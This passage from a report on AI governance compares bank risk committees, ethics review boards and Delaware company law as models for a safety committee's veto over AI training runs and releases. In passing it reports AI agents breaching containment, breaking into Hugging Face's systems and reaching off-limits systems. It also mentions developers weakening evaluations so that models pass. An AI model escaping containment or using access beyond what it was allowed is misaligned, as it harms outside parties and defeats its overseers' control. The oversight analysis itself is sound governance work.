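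SVB and JPMorgan both made risk look smaller by changing how they measured it. An AI developer could do the same by dropping a difficult test, giving the model fewer tools during an evaluation or assuming less skilled attackers. Such changes are often reasonable, and directors would struggle to judge them. The safety officer should therefore approve any change to a test used in a release decision, and the company should run the old and new versions side by side at least once. If only the new version puts the model below a threshold, the committee should see both results.

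Pay needs more thought at an AI developer than at most banks, because senior staff often hold a lot of company stock. A safety officer with $20 million in shares gains $1 million if a launch raises the price by 5%. Paying the officer mostly in cash would help. A rule against moving straight into a product job would also help, given what happened to the risk directors at HBOS.

AI developers would find it harder to reproduce another advantage of banks, which share some measures of risk, such as the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets, and have legal minimums for them. These measures can mislead. Every bank in Aebi and colleagues' sample was above the 4% minimum for the main capital ratio in 2006, and the average bank then lost 38% of its share value in 18 months. Committee chairs also told Stulz and colleagues that risk has no equivalent of the accounting rulebook. Still, a bank director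 can compare the bank's capital with that of its rivals, while a director at an AI developer has no agreed number for how likely a model is to escape containment or help someone build a weapon.

Banks can also check many of their forecasts quickly. If a bank expects to lose more than $100 million on one trading day in a hundred, it should see two or three such days a year, and twenty would show that its model was wrong. If an AI developer's committee makes fifteen decisions a year and puts the chance of severe harm from each at 0.1%, it should expect one case of severe harm in about 67 years. Even if the true risk were ten times higher, the first case would take almost seven years on average to occur. The committee would learn faster by tracking smaller failures, such as how often AI agents reach systems that are off limits to them, and asking the safety officer to predict the number.

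External supervision is the biggest gap in the comparison between banks and AI developers. Stulz and colleagues cite research by Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser showing that banks take less risk when supervisors scrutinize them more closely. In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, an earlier version of the Dodd-Frank study, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) found that bank risk fell after the law passed, but not because of the committees or CROs. Many other things changed in those years, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it raises the possibility that a developer could copy a bank's whole internal structure and still lack the supervision that did most to reduce risk.

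Unlike a bank supervisor, the outside testers in OpenAI's pilot cannot order the company to change anything. Unless a law creates such a supervisor for AI, a board can only imitate one. The board could let its risk committee choose the testers, give the testers access to raw records and allow them to report to directors without going through management. Only the committee should be able to end the testers' contract early, for the same reason that a chief executive should not have sole power to dismiss the CRO.

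## Ethics review boards for human research as a model

American law requires hospitals and universities to have the kind of veto that bank rules leave optional. An institutional review board (IRB) can refuse a study on human subjects, and nobody else at the institution can then approve it. This is the clearest example of a binding veto inside an organisation. About 2,300 IRBs operate in the United States, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

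### A refusal that officials cannot reverse

The main rules for these boards are known as the Common Rule because the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and 19 other federal bodies follow them. Section 46.112 of HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) lets an institution's officials reject research that its IRB has approved, but bars them from approving research that an IRB has not approved. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the same rule for research on drugs and medical devices, in eCFR's *§ 56.112 Review by institution*.

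A board needs at least five members (46.107), including a scientist, a nonscientist and somebody with no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflict of interest may answer questions about a study but not take part in its review. A majority of members must attend, including a nonscientist but not necessarily the outsider, and a majority of those present must vote in favour. On a board of five, two votes can therefore be enough.

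Section 46.109 lets an IRB approve a study, require changes or refuse it. If it refuses, it must give written reasons and let the researcher respond. The IRB may send someone to observe the research. Under section 46.113, it can suspend or end its approval if researchers break its conditions or if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm. An IRB can therefore withdraw approval it has already given, a power that a committee with only a veto would lack.

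Federal funding gives these rules much of their force. An institution that wants federal funding for research on people must give the government a written assurance that it will follow the rules. Usually it must also certify that an IRB has approved each funded study, and the study cannot begin until the government receives that certification. HHS's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) can restrict or suspend the assurance. In July 2001, after a healthy volunteer named Ellen Roche died in an asthma study that a Johns Hopkins board had approved, OHRP suspended nearly all of the institution's federally funded research on people for several days.

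The FDA's rules apply to research on the products it regulates, whoever pays for it. The agency can stop a review board from approving new studies, stop existing studies from enrolling more people, and eventually disqualify the board. Privately funded research on a new surgical technique, for example, may fall outside both the FDA's rules and the separate rules for federally funded research. Most AI training also falls outside both, because developers fund it themselves and the model is not a human subject.

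The veto also has a gap, because the Common Rule does not protect board members from removal and an institution may rely on an outside board. A dean cannot approve a study that the board has rejected, but may be able to find another board that will.

### One trial from submission to continuing review

GAO describes a trial called SUPPORT, which ran at 22 American sites between 2004 and 2009. Premature babies often need extra oxygen, but too much can damage their eyes. The researchers randomly assigned babies to a higher or a lower oxygen level, both within accepted medical guidelines, to find out which was better.

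Today the researchers would first submit a protocol that describes exactly what they plan to do, along with the consent form for parents. One board would normally review a federally funded trial for all the American sites. In the past, each site usually went to its own board.

The board would then apply the criteria in section 46.111. It would check that the researchers had minimised the risks, and that the remaining risks were reasonable given the benefits to the babies and the importance of the knowledge. It would also look at how the researchers chose their subjects, obtained consent, protected privacy and monitored the data for signs of harm.

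Once the board approved the trial, the researchers could enrol babies. They would need the board's approval for any change to the protocol, except to remove an immediate hazard, and would have to report unexpected problems promptly. The board would review the trial at least once a year, or more often if it thought the risk required it, until only data analysis or routine follow-up remained.

One experienced board member may be able to approve a study alone if its risk is no greater than what people face in daily life or a routine medical examination. That member cannot refuse a study, however, and has to send a doubtful one to the full board.

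In the SUPPORT trial of premature babies, those given less oxygen had less eye disease, but more of them died. The federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) opened an investigation in 2011. Two years later, it found that the consent form approved at the lead site, the University of Alabama at Birmingham, had left out reasonably foreseeable risks, including a higher risk of death in one group and of eye disease in the other. The leaders of the National Institutes of Health, which had funded the trial, publicly defended it. OHRP put its enforcement on hold while it wrote guidance on which risks count as reasonably foreseeable, and it had still not finished that guidance in January 2023.

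Two parts of the same department therefore disagreed about whether a board had properly applied a fairly basic standard. Refusing the trial could also have done harm. After it, the American Academy of Pediatrics changed its guidelines to favour more oxygen because of the lower risk of death.

### The same steps for a training run

An AI developer could copy most of this procedure.

| Stage | Study on people | Training run |
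|---|---|---|
| Submission | Protocol and consent form | Training plan, forecast of the model's abilities, containment and monitoring |
| Reviewers | At least five people, including a nonscientist and an outsider | Directors, including one with no financial stake in the company, and technical advisers without a vote |
| Main criterion | Risks minimised and reasonable for the expected benefit | The same, with harm to outsiders and harm from later use included |
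| Fresh review | Changed protocol, unexpected problem, or a year since the last review | New tools or internet access, abilities above the forecast, a breach of containment, or a planned checkpoint |
| Suspension | Broken conditions or unexpected serious harm | Broken conditions or a serious near miss |

The submission would have to be specific enough for someone to notice a departure from it. A useful plan would name the monitors, the systems the agents may reach and the results that would make staff stop, rather than just say "We will monitor the agents." Under the Common Rule, boards decide which studies need someone other than the researchers to check that nothing important has changed. At an AI developer, security staff could make this check by comparing the run's logs with the approved plan.

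A shorter review would make sense for training too. One reviewer could approve a run that was no riskier than work the company already did safely, or a small change such as repairing a broken grader. As in an IRB, a reviewer with doubts would pass the request to the committee, and the company would hold the run until the committee decided.

The rule on conflicts of interest would be harder to accept. It would let the head of research explain a training run to the committee but not vote on it. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, by contrast, give the head or vice-president of research one of the vetoes. A veto adds little protection when its holder wants the run to go ahead, though it does no harm if others can still refuse.

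Two of the IRB criteria do not carry over to AI models. First, nobody can obtain consent from everyone a model might affect. Second, under section 46.111, boards should not consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". That rule would exclude much of the danger from an AI model, since the worst harm may come after training, from what people do with the model or what the model itself does.

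Annual review would also be far too slow, since OpenAI's agents were back on the internet by the day after the July restart. Reviews triggered by events such as a containment breach would work better.

### How reliable the boards are

The best-known test of the system was an undercover GAO investigation, which Kutz (2009) described to Congress in *Human Subjects Research*. Investigators invented a device to help women heal after surgery and gave it fake specifications that matched the FDA's examples of devices with significant risk. They then sent three commercial boards a plan to test it on people. One board called the device "probably very safe" in its minutes and approved the plan by seven votes to none, after asking for a simpler consent form.

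The other two boards asked questions that the investigators did not have the expertise to answer. A member of one called the proposal the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The board that approved the proposal believed a false statement that the FDA had already cleared the device, which it could have checked in a public database. None of the three questioned the researcher's forged medical licence. ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* identified the approving board as Coast IRB in Colorado, which admitted that it had trusted its members' credentials too much and later closed.

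Three boards are far too few to estimate an error rate, and the investigators had picked boards with lighter paperwork. But the test shows why letting companies choose their reviewers is dangerous. If each board had a one in three chance of passing a bad study, and they judged independently, a company that tried three boards would get at least one approval about 70% of the time. In 2002 the FDA considered making companies tell a board about earlier reviews, but it dropped the idea in 2006.

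The investigators also set up a fake IRB, with a mailbox for an office and advertisements promising "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a plan involving invasive surgery. HHS registered the board and accepted an assurance from a fake device company that named the board as its reviewer. Kutz reported that three HHS employees handled about 300 registrations and 300 assurances a month, without checking whether the information in them was true. HHS officials thought further checks would not be worthwhile even with more staff, because they expected a later funding application to expose any fraud.

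Honest boards also disagree about ordinary research. Lee Green and three colleagues reported in 2006 that they had sought approval for one observational study at 43 Department of Veterans Affairs clinics. The study was designed to qualify for the shorter, expedited review. Ten sites granted that, 31 required full review, one exempted the study, and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took 52 to 798 days, with a median of 286, and the process used about 4,680 hours of staff time. Most of the revisions were to the wording of the consent form, and only 12% of the sites asked for any change of substance or procedure.

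Those delays were unusually long. In a survey of 263 boards by the research organisation RAND, cited by GAO, full review took an average of about 25 days at government boards and 44 at university boards. A 44-day delay would cost an AI developer about $320 million in sales if its new model would bring in $220 million a month, the earlier estimate for a model that added a tenth to OpenAI's revenue. A committee could avoid most of this delay by starting its review during training and by meeting weekly, as many commercial IRBs do.

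It is hard to tell whether all this effort protects people. GAO found in 2023 that neither OHRP nor the FDA had assessed how effective the boards were. The agencies inspect boards for compliance with the rules, but not very often. OHRP completed 88 inspections in the 12 fiscal years to 2021, about seven a year. The FDA averaged 133 a year and found violations serious enough for official action in 4% of them. Of OHRP's routine inspections, 52% found that the board had broken at least one rule.

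These percentages measure different things, since OHRP's figure includes minor breaches. But OHRP also inspects more thoroughly. It sends eight to ten people, who read 30 to 50 studies and sit in on a board meeting, while FDA inspectors read up to three studies. An AI regulator that mainly inspected paperwork might get a similarly reassuring picture.

GAO asked the agencies to look for ways to measure effectiveness. They consulted experts, and GAO closed the recommendation even though HHS had not adopted a new measure. In December 2025 OHRP reported that staff cuts were slowing its work on more accurate records and better-targeted inspections. By then HHS had disbanded the committee that advised it on protecting research subjects, according to Mondaq's *HHS Cuts Impacting Human Subject Research*. In early 2026 HHS announced changes to the assurance, partly to reduce unnecessary burden on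 institutions. The boards' legal veto has not changed, but the government seems to be becoming less able to check how they use it.

### Boards paid by the companies they review

Commercial boards charge for their reviews. GAO calls them independent because they do not belong to an institution that conducts research. They handled 25% of the drug research in the FDA's data in 2012 and 48% in 2021, although the pandemic may have inflated the later figure by slowing work at universities. Two firms backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92% of the commercial boards' share in 2021.

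A commercial board that refuses too often may lose customers, and several of the experts GAO interviewed thought such boards might approve studies quickly to please clients. The Office of Senator Warren (2023) argued that private equity had worsened both conflicts of interest and gaps in oversight. Warren was one of three senators who had requested the GAO report.

Commercial boards have some good answers to their critics. They can pay their members and hire more staff, whereas university boards rely largely on volunteers with other jobs. Some commercial boards also bar members from owning shares in the firm and keep sales staff out of meetings. University boards have conflicts of interest too. Universities earn money from the research their boards review, and in a 2015 survey of board members at academic institutions, a quarter of those who reported a personal conflict had voted on a study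 it affected.

The inspection data are slightly worse for commercial boards. The FDA found serious violations in 7% of its inspections of them, compared with 4% overall. Many of the rules concern minutes and written procedures, however, so the violations are weak evidence about whether participants were less safe. In 2024 the FDA found that commercial boards reviewed about half of the research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it had selected for inspection. It now plans to inspect each commercial board at least every five years.

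A commercial reviewer of AI training runs would probably have a worse conflict of interest than WCG, which has many clients. A firm that reviewed the largest training runs might have only five, and losing one could cost it a fifth of its income. Developers could reduce the pressure by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the reviewer. They should also have to disclose any earlier refusal to approve a run.

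### Ethics reviews for AI research

Stanford University created the Ethics and Society Review, described in *ESR* (2021), to cover the long-range effects that IRBs leave out. Researchers applying for grants from a major AI programme at the university describe the harm their project might do to society and how they would reduce it. A panel from several disciplines responds, and the researchers receive the money only after they have completed the process.

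The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the range of people consulted, misuse of the results and unrepresentative data. In a survey of participating researchers, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. This is encouraging, since the review could have been a formality, but the researchers were judging their own projects, and nobody measured whether the changes prevented harm. The review also depends on control of funding. An AI developer could copy this by having its committee release the computing power for a large training run in stages.

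AI conferences review ethics much later, when researchers submit a finished paper. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) reports that in 2021 NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, accepted several papers subject to ethical conditions and rejected one on ethical grounds. The organisers of ICLR, another conference, screened 190 flagged papers in 2023. Review at this stage may make researchers more careful next time, but it comes too late to stop the experiment.

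*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) divides the design into five choices: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they bind, and its resources. The law settles most of these for an IRB, but an AI company has to decide them itself, and it can easily appoint impressive members while leaving the board's decisions advisory.

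Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an ethics board of this kind. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a school shooting in Texas, the company announced plans for such drones anyway. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The resignations may have caused the pause, but the members who left could not use the same method against a later project.

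OpenAI's guidelines for training runs are probably the closest any developer came to proposing IRB-style review in 2026, but senior executives hold the vetoes. OpenAI could move closer to the IRB model by adding its own version of section 46.112, under which no executive could approve a run without the Safety and Security Committee's approval.

### Bystanders and very large runs

IRBs protect people the researchers can usually identify. A participant can read the consent form, ask questions and decline, so the board is not the only protection. Hugging Face had no such chance before OpenAI's agents broke in. A committee reviewing a training run has to judge what risk is acceptable for people who will never hear of the run and so cannot correct the committee's mistakes.

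Institutional biosafety committees are a closer match in this respect. Federal guidelines require institutions that receive National Institutes of Health funding for work with genetically engineered organisms to have one. These committees consider what might escape from a laboratory, and at least two of their members must come from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community. Two outsiders on an AI risk committee could not represent everyone at risk, because a model could harm people anywhere, but they could still ask what the company would owe to strangers if its containment failed.

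A university IRB may review hundreds of studies a year, while an AI developer's committee might make only fifteen decisions, so the committee would have far fewer past cases to learn from. Its members would also come under much more pressure than an IRB usually does. Most university studies are modest, and refusing one upsets a few researchers, but refusing a developer's largest training run could upset the whole company.

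GAO found in 1996 that some IRBs spent only a minute or two on each review. A committee with only fifteen cases a year would have time to spend several days on each and could send its own experts to inspect the containment. It could also test itself as GAO tested IRBs, by asking staff to include an invented training plan with a serious flaw among the real ones.

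## Whether company law will enforce a committee's veto

An ethics board's refusal is binding because federal rules bar anyone else at the institution from approving the study. An AI developer that wants the same protection for its risk committee has to rely mostly on company law. For OpenAI and Anthropic, as for most large American companies, that means Delaware law. Although both operate mainly in California, courts generally apply the law of the state where a company is incorporated to disputes about its internal affairs.

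Delaware courts would probably enforce a committee's veto against a chief executive. Whether they would enforce it against the rest of the board depends mostly on which document grants the veto.

### Why a board can usually overrule its committee

Section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter puts a company's management under its board unless the law or the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. Section 141(c) lets the board create committees of one or more directors and give them nearly all of its powers, so a committee's decision can have the same force as the board's. If the board has authorised a committee to refuse releases, a chief executive who releases a model anyway has disobeyed the board, and the board can dismiss them.

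A board that created a committee by resolution can pass another resolution to narrow its powers, replace its members or dissolve it. On a board of nine with everyone present, five directors can abolish a committee of three even if all its members object. Those members would stay on the board, since only shareholders or a court can remove a director, but they would lose their veto.

Committee members can object before a board majority dissolves the committee, because directors can act without a meeting only if all of them consent. The majority would therefore have to hold a meeting, though many companies' bylaws allow one at a day's notice. The committee cannot protect itself by writing its powers into the bylaws, because section 141(c) bars committees from changing them.

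The same section is more helpful in an emergency. Unless the company's rules forbid it, a committee can pass its powers to a subcommittee of one director, who could then stop a release alone. The company can also lower the committee's quorum to a third of its members, which is two on a committee of five.

### Where to write the veto

A veto's strength depends on the document that contains it, and the simplest way to compare documents is by who can change them. The table lists them from the weakest to roughly the strongest.

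| Where the veto is written | Who can undo it | Who could sue | What a court could order, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management policy | The chief executive | Usually nobody under company law | Usually nothing before the release |
| Board resolution | A majority of directors | The company, through its board or an authorised committee | An order against a disobedient officer, within days |
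| Bylaw | Shareholders, and usually the board too | A shareholder | An injunction, within days or weeks |
| Contract with a shareholder | The company and that shareholder together | That shareholder | Performance of the contract within weeks, or damages much later |
| Certificate of incorporation | The board and a majority of the voting shares together | A shareholder | An injunction, within days or weeks |
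| Special class of shares, or directors with extra votes | As for the certificate, plus the special class if its rights would suffer | Holders of the special shares, or another shareholder | An injunction or a ruling on who is validly a director, within weeks |
| Undertaking to a public authority | The company and the authority together | The authority | An order to comply, once the authority decides to act |

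The Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes without a jury, moves quickly when delay would cause irreparable harm, but a company can release a model in an afternoon. If the committee learns of the release only afterward, a court could order the company to shut off access to the model, but no order can recall published weights. The committee therefore needs advance notice of a release as much as the right to refuse one.

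Enforcing the veto also requires somebody who can sue. A director cannot sue on the company's behalf just by being a director, as the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed in Schoon v. Smith in 2008. A shareholder can, but normally has to ask the board to act first or show that asking would be pointless. The easiest solution is to give the committee written authority to hire lawyers and sue in the company's name. A committee member who owns even one share would be a useful backup.

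A bylaw adds little to a resolution if the board can amend the bylaws, as it can at most large companies. If only shareholders can amend them, a bylaw can give the veto substantial protection. Section 141(b) allows a bylaw to require more than a simple majority of directors, so a company with nine directors could require eight of them to approve any release that the committee has refused, which would let any two directors block it.

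Delaware courts do not uphold every bylaw, though. In *Frechter v. Zier*, the Court of Chancery struck down a bylaw that required two-thirds of the voting shares to remove a director (Zeberkiewicz and Norman, 2017). In *Chesapeake v. Shore*, the Delaware courts rejected a supermajority bylaw because it unjustifiably restricted shareholders' power to influence the company through their votes. A safety bylaw that also made the whole board harder to replace would be open to the same challenge.

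The board can change the certificate only by proposing an amendment that the holders of a majority of the voting shares approve. This stops a hostile board from acting alone, but not a board whose chief executive or investors control most of the votes. The certificate's wording also matters, because section 124, in the Delaware Code's *Powers* subchapter, lets a shareholder ask a court to stop a company from doing something it has no power to do, and lets the state's attorney general ask it to stop "unauthorized business". A certificate that denies the company any power to release a refused model would probably fit this section better than one that only tells officers to seek approval.

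A certificate can also give some directors extra votes. Suppose three of nine directors sit on the safety committee, and each has two votes on releases. The other six directors then have only six of the board's 12 votes, so they cannot approve a release without a committee member's vote. But if one committee member misses the meeting, the six have a majority of the ten votes present. The company should therefore either require all three to attend or give them three votes each. With three votes each, however, the committee could approve a release against the wishes of everyone else.

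The Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter allows classes of shares with special voting powers. If a class elects its own directors, only that class can remove them without cause. Anthropic uses a special class of shares to let a trust elect directors. A committee of directors chosen this way depends on whoever holds the special shares, rather than on the chief executive's allies.

A commitment to a public authority is the hardest kind for a company to escape on its own. The main example is OpenAI's 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. But the authority has to notice a breach and be willing to go to court. A private shareholder with a clear right in the certificate of incorporation might well act sooner.

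### Hollinger: an owner abolishes a committee

The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Hollinger International v. Black* (2004) shows how far a court will go to protect a committee from an owner. Conrad Black controlled 72.8% of the votes in Hollinger International, which owned the Chicago Sun-Times and Britain's Daily Telegraph. He held those votes through a holding company, and his economic stake was only around 15%.

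In May 2003 a large shareholder demanded an investigation of more than $70 million in payments to Black and three other executives. Under pressure from the independent directors, Black signed an agreement to resign as chief executive, repay some money and lead a search for a deal that would benefit all shareholders. He then secretly arranged to sell the holding company, and with it control of Hollinger International, to the Barclay brothers, who wanted the Telegraph.

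The board formed a committee to respond. According to Mondaq, it included every director except Black, his wife and a close associate. Black used his votes to change the company's bylaws, abolishing the committee and requiring unanimous board approval for any significant decision. As a director, Black could then veto the company's attempts to defend itself.

The company sued, and the court ruled on 26 February 2004, the week after an expedited trial. Vice Chancellor Leo Strine held that the new bylaws were inequitable and therefore had no effect. He blocked the sale and upheld a temporary measure that the independent directors had adopted to prevent it. The Delaware Supreme Court agreed in April 2005, as *Supreme Court Affirms Chancery Court in Hollinger Case* (2005) reports.

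This is somewhat encouraging for safety committees. The court considered why Black had abolished the committee, as well as whether he had the votes, and it acted in time to stop the sale. But Black had broken a contract, misled the directors and diverted a valuable opportunity to himself. A board majority that sincerely thought its safety committee was too cautious would have done none of these things, and a court would probably let it dissolve the committee. The committee's case would be much stronger if the majority dissolved it to hide a bad test result or protect executives' bonuses.

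### Moelis: a contract that ties the board's hands

If the board can take back any power it grants, a company might instead promise the veto to someone outside the board. A long dispute over Moelis & Company, an investment bank, was mainly about whether Delaware law allows this.

The day before its shares began trading in 2014, the bank Moelis & Co signed an agreement with its founder and three affiliates. Morris James' *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co* (2024) describes the terms. The board needed the founder's prior approval for 18 categories of decision, including issuing preferred stock and taking on more than $20 million of debt. It also had to give his nominees seats on any committee it formed.

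A pension fund that owned shares sued almost nine years later. On 23 February 2024 the Court of Chancery ruled most of the terms invalid. It distinguished ordinary commercial contracts, which often restrict a company, from arrangements about who governs the company. The Delaware courts had long held that a governance arrangement outside the certificate cannot take away a significant part of the board's authority. The term about committee seats also violated section 141(c), according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Invalidates Stockholder Agreement Provisions* (2024).

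The company had granted the rights by contract, but Goodwin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Invalidates Governance Rights in Stockholder Agreement* (2024) notes that they would have been lawful in its certificate. The court suggested that the board could still issue the founder a single "golden share" of preferred stock with special voting and appointment rights. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Chancery Rejects Validity of “New Wave” Stockholder Agreement Terms* (2024) explains that the terms of such a share become part of the certificate. A board can issue one without a new shareholder vote if the certificate already lets it set the terms of preferred stock.

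The court also saw no meaningful difference between a right to consent and a right to veto, according to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Invalidates Consent Rights and Certain Designation-Related Rights*. That is reasonable when the question is who holds power over the board. But the difference still matters when a committee fails to act, so a company should not rely on a court to infer from the word "veto" what happens then.

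Many companies had similar agreements, and Delaware's legislature responded quickly. Section 122(18), in force since 1 August 2024, lets a company promise its current or prospective shareholders that it will not take a specified action without the consent of named people or bodies. A nonprofit that owned shares in an AI developer could therefore sign a contract requiring the developer to get its own safety committee's approval for every major release. The board could not cancel the contract by dissolving the committee.

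In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling, but only because the pension fund had sued too late. Davis, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis*, explain that the court did not decide whether the terms were valid. It held that they were at most "voidable", meaning a court could set them aside if somebody challenged them in time. According to O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026), in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund*, the court held this because the company could have achieved the same result lawfully, for instance through its certificate.

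Contracts are now a workable way to protect a safety veto, with some gaps. Section 122(18) covers only contracts with shareholders, so it would not help a chief risk officer whose employment contract included a veto over the board. A contract also cannot contradict the company's certificate of incorporation. Even if the contract is valid, Jenner & Block's *Validity of Stockholder Agreements with Delaware Corporations* warns that shareholders can still challenge directors' actions under it as a breach of fiduciary duty.

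The bigger difficulty is the remedy. A shareholder who sues for breach of contract normally has to prove a loss, but the early release of a dangerous model might raise the share price. The contract should therefore say that money would not be an adequate remedy and that the shareholder may ask a court to stop the release. Delaware judges often give such terms considerable weight. The shareholder can also agree to waive the veto, perhaps in return for something valuable, so the company should choose a shareholder who is unlikely to accept such an offer.

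### The duty to monitor safety

Directors can also be sued for ignoring safety altogether. Their duty of oversight comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that paid about $250 million over accusations that it had paid doctors to refer patients. Chancellor William Allen approved a modest settlement of the shareholders' suit and wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention. The Delaware Supreme Court later ruled that directors breach this duty if they make no real attempt to set up such a system, or if they have one and consciously ignore it.

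For years shareholders almost never won these cases. Then, in Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court revived a suit that a lower court had dismissed. It concerned Blue Bell, a Texas ice-cream maker whose products had spread listeria, killing three people. Inspectors and the company's own tests had found problems earlier, but the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The Supreme Court called food safety "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and the case later settled for $60 million.

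The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021. Two crashes of its 737 MAX had killed 346 people within five months. According to the shareholders' complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the directors did not regularly discuss it, and they treated the first crash mainly as a problem for the company's reputation. The court let the claim against the directors proceed. They settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

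The same reasoning could apply to an AI developer. Keeping dangerous models contained is arguably as central to its business as clean ice cream was to Blue Bell's. A board that had no safety committee and never asked about containment would be taking a real legal risk.

None of this gives a committee a veto. The duty requires directors to set up a way of hearing about danger and to take what they hear seriously, but not to reach any particular decision. If Boeing's directors had received a safety report every month, discussed it properly and kept the aircraft flying, the shareholders would have had a much weaker case. The suits also come after the harm, and any money normally goes to the company rather than to the people who were hurt.

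Shareholders also have to show bad faith, which is much harder than showing bad judgement. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed a similar claim against Citigroup's directors over the bank's subprime mortgage losses. The court was reluctant to turn a duty to watch for wrongdoing into a duty to avoid business risk. A judge might see the release of a powerful but legal AI model as closer to the business risk Citigroup took on mortgages than to the listeria contamination at Blue Bell.

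The duty does make it more awkward to overrule a committee. If the minutes show that three directors refused a release because the monitors did not work, and that the majority released the model anyway without asking about them, shareholders would have good evidence in a later lawsuit. A committee should therefore put its reasons in writing even when it expects to lose the vote.

### What public benefit status adds

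OpenAI's main business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC's directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate. This duty helps a committee that refuses a profitable release, because its members can openly say they put the public's safety ahead of some profit.

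Section 365(b) equally protects directors who approve the release. A director who makes an informed decision without a conflict of interest has met the balancing duty unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company does not by itself count as a conflict, so a director with $20 million of stock could vote to overrule the committee and still be protected.

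Delaware's first written decision on the duties of a public benefit corporation's directors came on 29 July 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, by Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, describes a company that was short of cash and accepted financing from two existing investors. The deal could raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued the independent directors who had approved it, arguing that they had not looked hard enough for a better offer.

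The court dismissed the case. In an ordinary company, directors who sell control must seek the best price for shareholders. The court held that a PBC's directors must balance the other interests too, and it found that section 365(b) protected these directors. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, observe that the section works much like the ordinary rule that courts defer to directors' business judgement. The case did not concern safety, but it suggests that a court would rarely second-guess a PBC's board over a release, whichever way the board decided.

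Very few people can bring such a case. Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to the public on account of the public benefit, so a person harmed by a model cannot bring one. Under section 367, shareholders must together own at least 2% of the company to enforce the balancing requirement. In a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 valued the company at about $500 billion, so 2% would have been worth about $10 billion, whereas $2 million of shares would have been enough if the company had been listed.

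A company can make the duty stricter in its certificate. By default, when directors have no conflict of interest, a failure to balance properly does not count as bad faith or disloyalty. A developer's certificate could provide that it does for safety decisions, which would make it harder for directors to escape personal liability. The section 367 threshold applies only to suits over the balancing requirement, so if the certificate contained a separate rule against releasing a model without the committee's approval, a shareholder with a single share could probably sue to enforce it.

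### How nonprofit directors differ

A nonprofit's directors have no shareholders whose profits they must weigh against safety. They owe their duties to the nonprofit's mission and the people that mission is meant to help. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents those people, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

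A well-drafted certificate of incorporation can protect a committee that refuses a release, but it does little about a committee that approves everything. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) argues that the attorneys general could in principle intervene if OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee failed to stop a dangerous release for commercial reasons. A court could then ask whether the committee should have used its veto, a kind of enforcement that ordinary company law mostly lacks.

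In practice, an attorney general has many other duties and would need evidence from inside the company, probably before the release. The directors may also have divided loyalties. When Not For Private Gain wrote, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the board of OpenAI's business, where they had to weigh shareholders' interests in most decisions. The nonprofit would also receive more shares if the company's share price rose at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives it a financial reason to favour speed. A director could sincerely believe that the money would serve the mission, and it would be hard to prove otherwise in court.

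### A safety committee required by law

Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, studied OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and concluded that the companies' unusual structures had not freed them from ordinary board problems, such as conflicts of interest. They want states' company law to require every AI start-up to have a board safety committee of three independent directors, all experts in AI safety. The committee would keep up with the risks, recommend a compliance framework to the full board and require regular audits.

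The main advantage of a legal requirement is that neither the board nor the shareholders could abolish the committee. But Fan and Nguyen's proposal would give the committee little power to refuse anything, because it would mainly review and recommend. They partly model it on the audit committees of listed companies, which must approve all of the auditor's work in advance. The proposal could have included the same power over training runs and releases.

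They also rely on a federal regulation that they say requires audit, pay and nominating committees. The passages they quote mostly require companies to disclose whether they have such committees. Much of the requirement to have these committees comes from stock exchanges' listing rules. A legislature that copied the regulation too closely could produce a law about disclosure.

Keeping committee members independent would also be difficult. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the venture capital industry's trade association could publish a list of candidates, and they describe that industry as tight-knit. An expert who hoped to join several start-up boards might not want a reputation for blocking products. There may also be too few experts for hundreds of companies.

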